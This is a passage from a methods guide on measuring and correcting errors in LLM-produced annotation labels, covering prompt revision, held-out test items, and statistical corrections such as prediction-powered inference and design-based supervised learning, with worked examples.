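He and colleagues could tell which revisions helped because they had thousands of expert labels to test against. Many people instead revise a prompt by reading the model's output and changing whatever looks wrong. *Prompting in the Dark* (He, Naphade and Huang, 2025) tested how well this works with 20 participants, who tried to get GPT-4o to match their own ratings of the sentiment of tweets about COVID-19 on a five-point scale. Each participant revised the prompt at least four times, then rated 50 new tweets by hand, and the researchers scored every version of the prompt against those ratings.

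After four revisions, accuracy had improved for nine participants, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. The average rose from 54.2% to 55.3%. Each of the 50 test tweets counts for two percentage points, so some of the individual changes are noise, but there is little sign that revising helped overall. Even so, participants gave the tool an average of 6.4 out of 7 when asked whether it had helped to improve their prompts.

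Reading more output may help. Six of the ten participants who saw 50 tweets per round improved their prompt, compared with three of the ten who saw 10. Seeing the model's explanations may hurt, since two of the eight participants who used them improved, compared with seven of the other 12. Both comparisons are weak because the groups were small and, in each case, the group that did worse had started with higher accuracy and so had more room to fall.

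The participants were mostly graduate students with little experience of large-scale annotation, and sentiment is subjective, so experts with a detailed codebook might do better. But experts can misjudge a revision too. The two tutoring experts expected the codebook based on their answers to help a model slightly more than the one based on their labels and reasons (7 against 6.5 out of 7), but the second helped more in the test.

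*Prompting in the Dark* recommends labelling 50 to 100 items before writing the prompt and showing the user only the prompt's score on them. Hiding the labelled items makes it harder to tailor the prompt to them, but some risk remains because a user can still keep whichever version happens to score best.

### Holding back test items

Choosing the best of several codebook versions by score makes the chosen one look better than it is. Suppose a team writes ten versions that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on 100 items. If the scores varied independently, the highest would be about 77% on average. Versions of the same codebook give most items the same label, so the exaggeration is usually smaller. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, the revised codebook raised macro F1 by 0.032 on the reports that had guided the revision and by only 0.003 on new ones.

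In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek each used ten abstracts with reference labels to revise the guidelines for marking diseases and other biomedical terms, then applied the revised guidelines to 100 other abstracts. One of GPT-5's new rules cut a common type of omission from seven cases to one in the original ten abstracts. On the other 100, all the revisions together typically raised F1 by only 0.01 to 0.03. Adding the original human guidelines to a bare prompt had raised it by 0.02 to 0.27, so it makes sense to supply the existing guidelines in full before trying to improve them.

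A project can hold back its own test items as follows:

1. Before revising anything, draw the test items at random and have experts label them without seeing the model's labels. Keep each conversation or document entirely in one set, because messages from the same conversation resemble each other.
2. Find problems and write rules using other items. Never use a test item as an example in the codebook.
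3. Run the old and new codebooks on the test items with the same model and settings, and count the labels that the revision corrects and spoils.
4. If the result leads to another revision, treat those test items as used and label a new set for the next test.

The test has to include enough items that the new rule affects. *When F1 Is Not Enough* derives a rough guide from the number of labels that change. If a revision corrects errors and causes none, about eight corrections are enough for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. To test a fix for an error that affects a share *p* of the items in a category, a team therefore needs about 8/*p* items from that category, or 100 if *p* is 8%.

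That is a minimum, because most revisions also make some correct labels wrong. By the same calculation, a revision that introduces one error for every two it corrects needs about 47 corrections and 24 new errors to give the same chance, which requires about six times as many items.

The reference labels may also need updating. Experts have to relabel the affected test items when a revision changes what counts, as when the Crowd Counting Consortium excluded labour strikes, but not when it only clarifies a rule they already followed. In the study by He and colleagues, the experts did not revisit labels they had agreed on as the codebook changed, so some of the mismatches with their final codebook may come from outdated labels.

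The test should use the model that will label the full dataset. On the summit codebook, a revision designed around Gemma 4 31B's errors raised that model's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered Llama-3.3-70B's macro F1 by 0.035.

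## Correcting conclusions with a random expert sample

A researcher who has 10,000 messages labelled usually wants an estimate, such as how common threats are or whether one group writes more of them. Labelling errors carry over into that estimate, and collecting more model labels doesn't remove those errors. A few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen items can correct the estimate, even if most of the wrong labels stay in the dataset.

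### How label errors distort a result

In the earlier example with 1,000 messages, the model found 80% of the threats and wrongly flagged 7.8% of the harmless messages. The share of threats it reports depends on both rates:

reported share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

With a true share of 10%, this gives 8% + 7% = 15%. The next table applies the formula to two groups of writers, A and B.

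| Model's errors | True share, A and B | Reported share, A and B | True difference | Reported difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates in both groups | 10% and 20% | 15.0% and 22.2% | 10 points | 7.2 points |
| More false positives in B (12.2%) | 10% and 10% | 15.0% and 19.0% | 0 | 4.0 points |

When the error rates are the same in both groups, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by a single factor, recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.72 here. Such errors shrink a real difference but can't create one. In the second row, the model wrongly flags more of B's harmless messages, perhaps because B uses more violent slang, and this creates a reported difference where none exists. With 5,000 messages per group, that difference is more than five standard errors from zero, and more messages would only make it look more certain. Ashwin and colleagues' false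 finding about parents' ambitions for boys is an error of this kind.

Adjusting both groups with the model's overall error rates can enlarge a false difference between them. Across the two groups in the second row, the false positive rate is 10%. Solving the formula for the true share gives 7.1% for A and 12.9% for B, so the false difference grows from 4 points to 5.7. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of statistical patterns in online conversations, reports a similar failure. LLM labels were biased on every forum it tested, though not in chatbot dialogues, and how much the errors distorted the results depended on where in a conversation they fell. Agreement with human labels didn't reveal the problem, and correcting for measured error rates didn't fix it. The study recommends a human-labelled sample stratified by the conversational feature being studied.

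Label errors also distort regression slopes. If the label is the outcome and group membership is the predictor, the slope is the difference between the groups, so the table applies. If the label is the predictor, the calculation is different. Suppose moderators delete 40% of threats and 10% of other messages, a difference of 30 points. Only 53% of the messages the model flags are threats, as are 2% of those it doesn't flag. Moderators therefore delete 26% of the flagged messages and 11% of the rest, so the apparent effect is only 15 points.

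Nearly all of that loss comes from false positives. Without them the difference would be 29 points, whereas without the missed threats it would be 18. But *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on LLM labels used as the treatment in a regression, found that in its own application removing the misses removed all of the bias and removing the false positives removed none, so checking only the flagged items would not have reduced the bias. The paper recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged items and hiding the outcome (in the example, whether moderators deleted the message) from the person who checks them.

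For ordered scores, Fang and colleagues simulated a regression of student performance on goal specificity, with a true slope of 0.50. Without labelling error, the estimated slope was 0.49. Adding one point to every specificity score left the slope at 0.49 but made the average specificity one point too high. Random errors in the scores reduced the slope to 0.29, although such errors can leave the average unchanged.

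### How often the conclusion changes

In *Large Language Model Hacking* (September 2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets and had 18 models produce 13 million labels, using several prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They ran each test once with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and counted the LLM result as wrong if it changed the conclusion.

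| Type of error | GPT-4o | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference where the human labels show none | 26.3% | 25.8% |
| Misses a difference that the human labels show | 31.7% | 59.1% |
| Finds a significant difference in the wrong direction | 4.3% | 15.7% |
| Overall risk | 31.2% | 50.3% |

The overall risk gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference, so it is the sum of the three rows divided by two. The strongest models all had risks between 31% and 35%. Random labels had a risk of 52.6%, so the smallest models were barely better than guessing. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real difference, the estimated size of that difference was off by 41% on average.

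The reference conclusion comes from a significance test, so a hypothesis with a *p*-value of 0.06 counts as having no difference. Small changes in the labels can easily make such a result significant, and the false positive rate approached 70% for hypotheses with *p*-values just above the threshold. Baumann and colleagues report that their estimates stayed largely stable when they allowed for uncertainty in the reference. They also dropped texts on which the human annotators disagreed, which should have made the task easier for the models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and they had at most 20 tokens for an answer, which left no room for reasoning. Current models probably do better, but nobody has repeated the test with them on this scale.

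#### Prompts, human agreement and accuracy

Prompt style hardly predicted whether a conclusion would be wrong. In a regression on all combinations of hypothesis, model and prompt, the use of examples and the level of detail together accounted for about 0.1% of the explained variance. The model's F1 accounted for 7.7% and the task for 20.8%. On one task, labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time. All predictors together explained only 15% of the variance, so a researcher can't use them to tell which conclusions are correct.

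The exact prompt can still decide an individual result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a real difference, at least one tested combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. With only the seven best models, the figure was 69.7%. A researcher who tries several prompts and reports the most interesting result could therefore report a false effect, even unintentionally. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, registering that choice publicly, and reporting every combination tried.

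They also found no significant correlation between human agreement and the risk of a wrong conclusion. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because they had removed the disputed texts. Agreement was therefore perfect on most of the tasks where they could measure it, which left little variation to correlate with risk. Still, the result shows that wrong conclusions can occur even when humans agree perfectly on the remaining texts.

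#### What a small human sample achieves

With 100 randomly chosen human labels and no LLM labels, the false positive rate was around 10%. Adding the LLM's labels for all the other texts raised it to between 30% and 38%. This is because, if 100 of 10,000 labels come from people, the other 99% still contain the model's bias. With 1,000 human labels alone, the overall risk fell to about 20%, lower than with any method that used LLM labels. Human labels are far more useful for measuring the model's error than for just replacing some of its labels.

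### Prediction-powered inference for an average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present a general way to do this. For an average, it starts from an identity:

average expert label = average model label + average of (expert label − model label)

The first term on the right is easy to compute because the model can label everything. The second needs expert labels, but a random sample is enough to estimate it. Survey statisticians have long used this calculation, which they call the difference estimator.

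Suppose the model from the earlier example labels 10,000 messages and flags 15% of them. Experts and the model then both label another 500 messages, drawn at random from the same source. If the sample is typical, the labels compare as follows.

| In the random sample | Messages | Expert − model |
|---|---|---|
| Both say threat | 40 | 0 |
| Only the model says threat | 35 | −1 |
| Only the expert says threat | 10 | +1 |
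| Neither says threat | 415 | 0 |

The average difference is (10 − 35) / 500, or −5 percentage points. The corrected estimate is 15% − 5% = 10%, which is the true share. The correction works however bad the model is, because it makes no assumption about the model's errors.

The sample also introduces some uncertainty. With *n* expert labels and *N* model labels, the standard error is:

√(variance of (expert − model) / *n* + variance of the model's labels / *N*)

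Here the standard error is √(0.0875/500 + 0.1275/10,000), or 1.37 points. The experts' 500 labels alone would also give an estimate of 10%, with a standard error of √(0.09/500), or 1.34 points, so adding the 10,000 model labels makes the estimate slightly less precise. The model and the experts disagree on 45 of the 500 messages, almost as many as the 50 that contain a threat, so the differences between their labels vary nearly as much as the expert labels do.

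#### Choosing how much to trust the model

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ:

estimate = experts' average + λ × (model's average on the 10,000 − model's average on the 500)

The estimate uses only the experts' labels when λ = 0 and matches the original method when λ = 1. With values in between, the model's labels partly correct for an unusual sample. Suppose experts find threats in 11.5% of the sample, and the model flags 17% of the sample but 15% of the other messages. The sample probably contains too many threats, so setting λ to 0.49 lowers the estimate by about one point, to 10.5%.

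The best weight for an average is:

λ = covariance of expert and model labels / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the model's labels)

In the example, this is 0.065 / (1.05 × 0.1275), or about 0.49.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 15% | 0.36 points | 14.3% to 15.7% |
| Expert labels alone | 10% | 1.34 points | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| Full weight on the model (λ = 1) | 10% | 1.37 points | 7.3% to 12.7% |
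| Best weight (λ = 0.49) | 10% | 1.08 points | 7.9% to 12.1% |

The first interval is the narrowest and the only one that doesn't contain the true share. With the best weight, the estimate is as precise as one from about 770 expert labels, so the model has saved the experts 270. If ρ is the correlation between expert and model labels, the general formula is:

equivalent number of expert labels = *n* / (1 − ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*))

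Here ρ is 0.61. Labelling a million messages with the same model would barely help, because the standard error could never fall below 1.07 points. A better model that found 90% of the threats and wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless messages would help a lot, making the 500 expert labels worth about 1,600.

The best weight has to be estimated from the data, and it can differ greatly between labels. In the survey that Ye and colleagues analysed, it ranged from 0 to 0.72 across 68 questions, and the model's answers were no use on the questions where it was 0.

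The confidence interval also assumes that nobody has used the expert sample to improve the model. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same items to train the model and correct its estimate will make the model's errors look too small and the interval too narrow. Revising a prompt until it does well on the 500 messages would have a similar effect.

### Correcting a regression

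Most researchers want to explain a label as well as count it. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, simulated a regression in which the labels were 90% accurate. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. Their solution, design-based supervised learning (DSL), gives every item a corrected value that can go into an ordinary regression:

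1. Draw a random sample for the experts, and record each item's probability of being in it.
2. Use those expert labels to train a small statistical model that predicts the expert's label from the LLM's label and anything else known about the item. Predict each item with a version trained on other items, so that no expert label helps to predict itself.
3. For items outside the sample, use the prediction as the value. For items in the sample, add (expert label − prediction) / probability of selection.
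4. Run the regression on these values.

Suppose experts label a random tenth of the items, and the prediction for one item is 0.7. If the item isn't in the sample, its value is 0.7. If it is in the sample and the expert says yes (a label of 1), its value is 0.7 + (1 − 0.7)/0.1 = 3.7. A label of 3.7 makes no sense for a single item, but over repeated samples the average is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 3.7 = 1, which is the expert's label. The average would also be 1 if the prediction were 0.2, so a bad prediction makes the values noisier but doesn't bias them.

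Egami and colleagues tested DSL on 18 datasets. The table shows three of the tasks in which they used 100 expert labels and the open model Flan-UL2 to estimate how common each category was. "Typical error" is the root mean squared error, in percentage points.

| Task | LLM accuracy | Intervals containing the truth, LLM alone | The same, DSL | Typical error, LLM alone | Experts alone | DSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
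| Misinformation | 77.6% | 0.6% | 96.2% | 9.2 | 5.0 | 4.3 |
| Emotion | 70.3% | 67.2% | 94.0% | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Toxicity | 56.6% | 0% | 94.8% | 34.9 | 5.0 | 4.9 |

On toxicity, the model was so inaccurate that DSL was hardly better than using the expert labels alone. On emotion, the uncorrected labels had the smallest typical error, because the model's mistakes largely cancelled out, but their confidence intervals were still far too narrow. A researcher also couldn't have predicted that small error from the model's accuracy, because the model was more accurate on misinformation and yet its labels gave a worse estimate there.

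Free software exists for both methods. Fang and colleagues list the Python package ppi_py, which corrects errors in the outcome of a regression, and the R package dsl, which can also correct errors in a predictor.

### Sampling doubtful items more often

Expert labels are most informative where the LLM is likely to be wrong. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues, 2024) presents confidence-driven inference, which uses the LLM's stated confidence to choose items for expert labeling while keeping the selection random. As expert labels come in, the method trains a small model to predict the LLM's error from its confidence. Each item's chance of selection is then proportional to the square root of its expected squared error. For yes/no labels, the expected squared error is the chance that the LLM's label is wrong.

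The three groups from the routing example show how this works with 500 expert labels.

| Group | Items | Model's error rate | Items sampled | Chance of selection | Weight of each sampled item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6,000 | 3% | 176 | 2.9% | 34 |
| Middling | 2,500 | 15% | 164 | 6.6% | 15 |
| Doubtful | 1,500 | 40% | 160 | 10.7% | 9 |

Each item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so a sampled item also stands for similar items that the experts didn't see. Doubtful items make up 32% of the sample but only 15% of the dataset, so without the weights the model would look much worse than it is. If false positives and false negatives balance, and the model's labels get full weight, this sample is as precise as a uniform random sample with about 30% more expert labels.

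For an average, the estimate is the mean over all items of:

λ × model label + (expert label − λ × model label) / chance of selection

The second part applies only to sampled items. The method chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so misleading confidence scores or poor labels reduce the benefit but don't bias the result. Gligorić and colleagues tested the method on politeness, views on global warming and political bias in the media. In each setting, it reduced the number of human labels needed by over 25%.

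#### Why routed items are not enough

A project that sends experts only the low-confidence items can't rely on those labels alone for the correction, even if it has many of them. DSL and confidence-driven inference both require every item to have a known chance of selection above zero, and under this routing all the other items have a chance of zero.

Suppose the model produces 700 false positives and misses 200 threats in 10,000 messages. Experts label the 1,000 messages with the lowest confidence and find 350 of the false positives and 50 of the missed threats. If we treat those 1,000 as a random sample, the average difference between expert and model is −30 points, and the "corrected" share of threats is the model's 15% minus 30 points, or −15%.

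Replacing the 1,000 labels with the experts' labels is more sensible, and lowers the estimate from 15% to 12%. The estimate is still two points too high because the other 9,000 messages contain 350 false positives and only 150 missed threats. The researcher couldn't learn this from the routed items, and the confident errors could just as well have included more missed threats than false positives.

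The solution is to add a random sample of the other messages. If experts label 300 of the 9,000, each one stands for 30 messages. On average, these labels will show that the model overstates the share of threats among the 9,000 by 2.2 points. That is 2 points across the whole dataset, which lowers the estimate to 10%. The standard error is about 1.2 points, and it depends only on the 300 random items, however many doubtful ones the experts have labelled. The audit of accepted labels described earlier can supply these items if the project records how it drew them.

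Baumann and colleagues also tried having people label the items the LLM was least confident about, and found that the sampling method made little difference on average. But that average covers hundreds of hypotheses, so it doesn't show whether the errors in a particular dataset are skewed in one direction.

### Does correction only trade one error for another?

In the same study, DSL and confidence-driven inference greatly reduced false positives. With 100 human labels, confidence-driven inference lowered the false positive rate to the intended 5%. But both methods missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than simply mixing human and LLM labels. With 1,000 human labels, neither method balanced false positives and missed differences better than the human labels alone. Baumann and colleagues conclude that correction reduces false positives at the expense of missing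 more real differences, and that researchers should often use only human labels.

Comparing the two groups of writers shows where the missed differences come from. Suppose groups A and B each have 5,000 messages, and experts label 250 from each. In the first column of results, threats make up 10% of A's messages and 14% of B's, and the model has the same error rates in both groups. In the second column, threats make up 10% of each group's messages, but the model has more false positives in B.

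| Method | Chance of finding the real difference | Chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Model labels alone | 97% | Over 99% |
| Expert labels alone | 28% | 5% |
| Corrected, with the best weight | 42% | 5% |

Correction misses far more real differences than using the model's labels alone. But the model's labels show a difference almost every time, whether or not there is one, so the fact that they catch 97% of real differences means very little. Baumann and colleagues call this trade-off between missed differences and false alarms inherent in statistics, not a failure of the methods. It is fairer to compare correction with using the expert labels alone, and correction finds the real difference more often than they do at the same risk of a false alarm.

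In theory, this should hold generally. Gligorić and colleagues and Angelopoulos and colleagues (in *PPI++*) both prove that with the best weight and a large enough sample, the corrected estimate is at least as precise as one from expert labels alone. It's less clear why Baumann and colleagues saw no such advantage. DSL has no adjustable weight like λ, and the guarantee for large samples may not hold for a few hundred labels. Many of their datasets were also small, and the human labels could cover up to 70% of a dataset, which leaves the LLM little to add. Their advice to rely on human labels makes sense there, but much less for a project with 500 expert labels and 100,000 texts.

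Correction also can't make up for a sample that is too small. In the example, an analysis with 250 expert labels per group misses a 4-point difference more than half the time, even with the model's labels added. A project team should calculate this before paying for any labels.

### When the expert labels contain errors

All of these methods treat the expert label as the truth, and even a small expert error rate can matter a lot when a label is rare. Suppose 10% of messages are threats, and the expert who checks the 500 random messages is right 95% of the time, on threats and harmless messages alike. On average, that expert would label 14% of messages as threats, 9.5% correctly and 4.5% wrongly. The correction would move the model's estimate only from 15% to 14%.

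Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, extend DSL to a common arrangement in which two people label a random sample and an adjudicator decides some of the items. Their method uses the adjudicated items to correct the two people's labels, then uses those corrected labels to correct the LLM's. Each step divides by the chance of selection, as in ordinary DSL.

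In simulations and on comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, the intervals remained reliable and the error was 10% to 17% lower than with the adjudicated labels alone. The error falls only if the two people's labels help predict the adjudicator's decision.

Most projects would need to change how they adjudicate to use Chew and Williams's method. An adjudicator usually sees only the items on which the two people disagree, and so misses any mistake they share. The method requires some chance of adjudication for the items they agree on too, although that chance can be lower. The adjudicator's decision still defines the right answer, so if the adjudicator misreads the codebook, the final result will have the same bias.

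### Keeping the model's probabilities

A yes/no label hides the difference between a message the model considers 55% likely to be a threat and one it considers 99% likely. *Beyond Hard Labels*, from November 2026, tested whether keeping the probabilities improves a corrected regression. GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B labelled news sentences for opinion and online comments for hate speech, and sorted protest reports by type. The correction used human labels for 100 news sentences (five judgments each), 300 comments and 450 protest reports.

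With correction, probabilities gave a lower error than hard labels in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reduction was 3.4% to 20.8% with prediction-powered inference at full weight, and 0.6% to 4.1% with DSL. The reduction is smaller with DSL because it already uses the expert labels to estimate how much weight to give the LLM's answer. Without correction, probabilities were better in only five of the nine combinations.

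The same experiment provides newer evidence on Baumann and colleagues' objection. DSL with probabilities had a lower error than the same number of human labels alone in all nine cases. On the protest reports, for example, its error was 4.1 to 4.3 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for human labels alone. Giving the model full weight was riskier, and on hate speech it did worse than human labels alone for two of the three models, even with probabilities.

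On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected labels had the lowest errors, at 3.4 to 4.1 points. The models' bias was apparently smaller than the sampling error that 450 human labels introduce. This is likely to happen more often as models improve, and it weakens the case for correction when a rough estimate is enough. On the opinion task, though, correction reduced the error of Qwen's probabilities from 16.8 points to 11.3. Researchers need a random expert sample to find out which case applies to their project.
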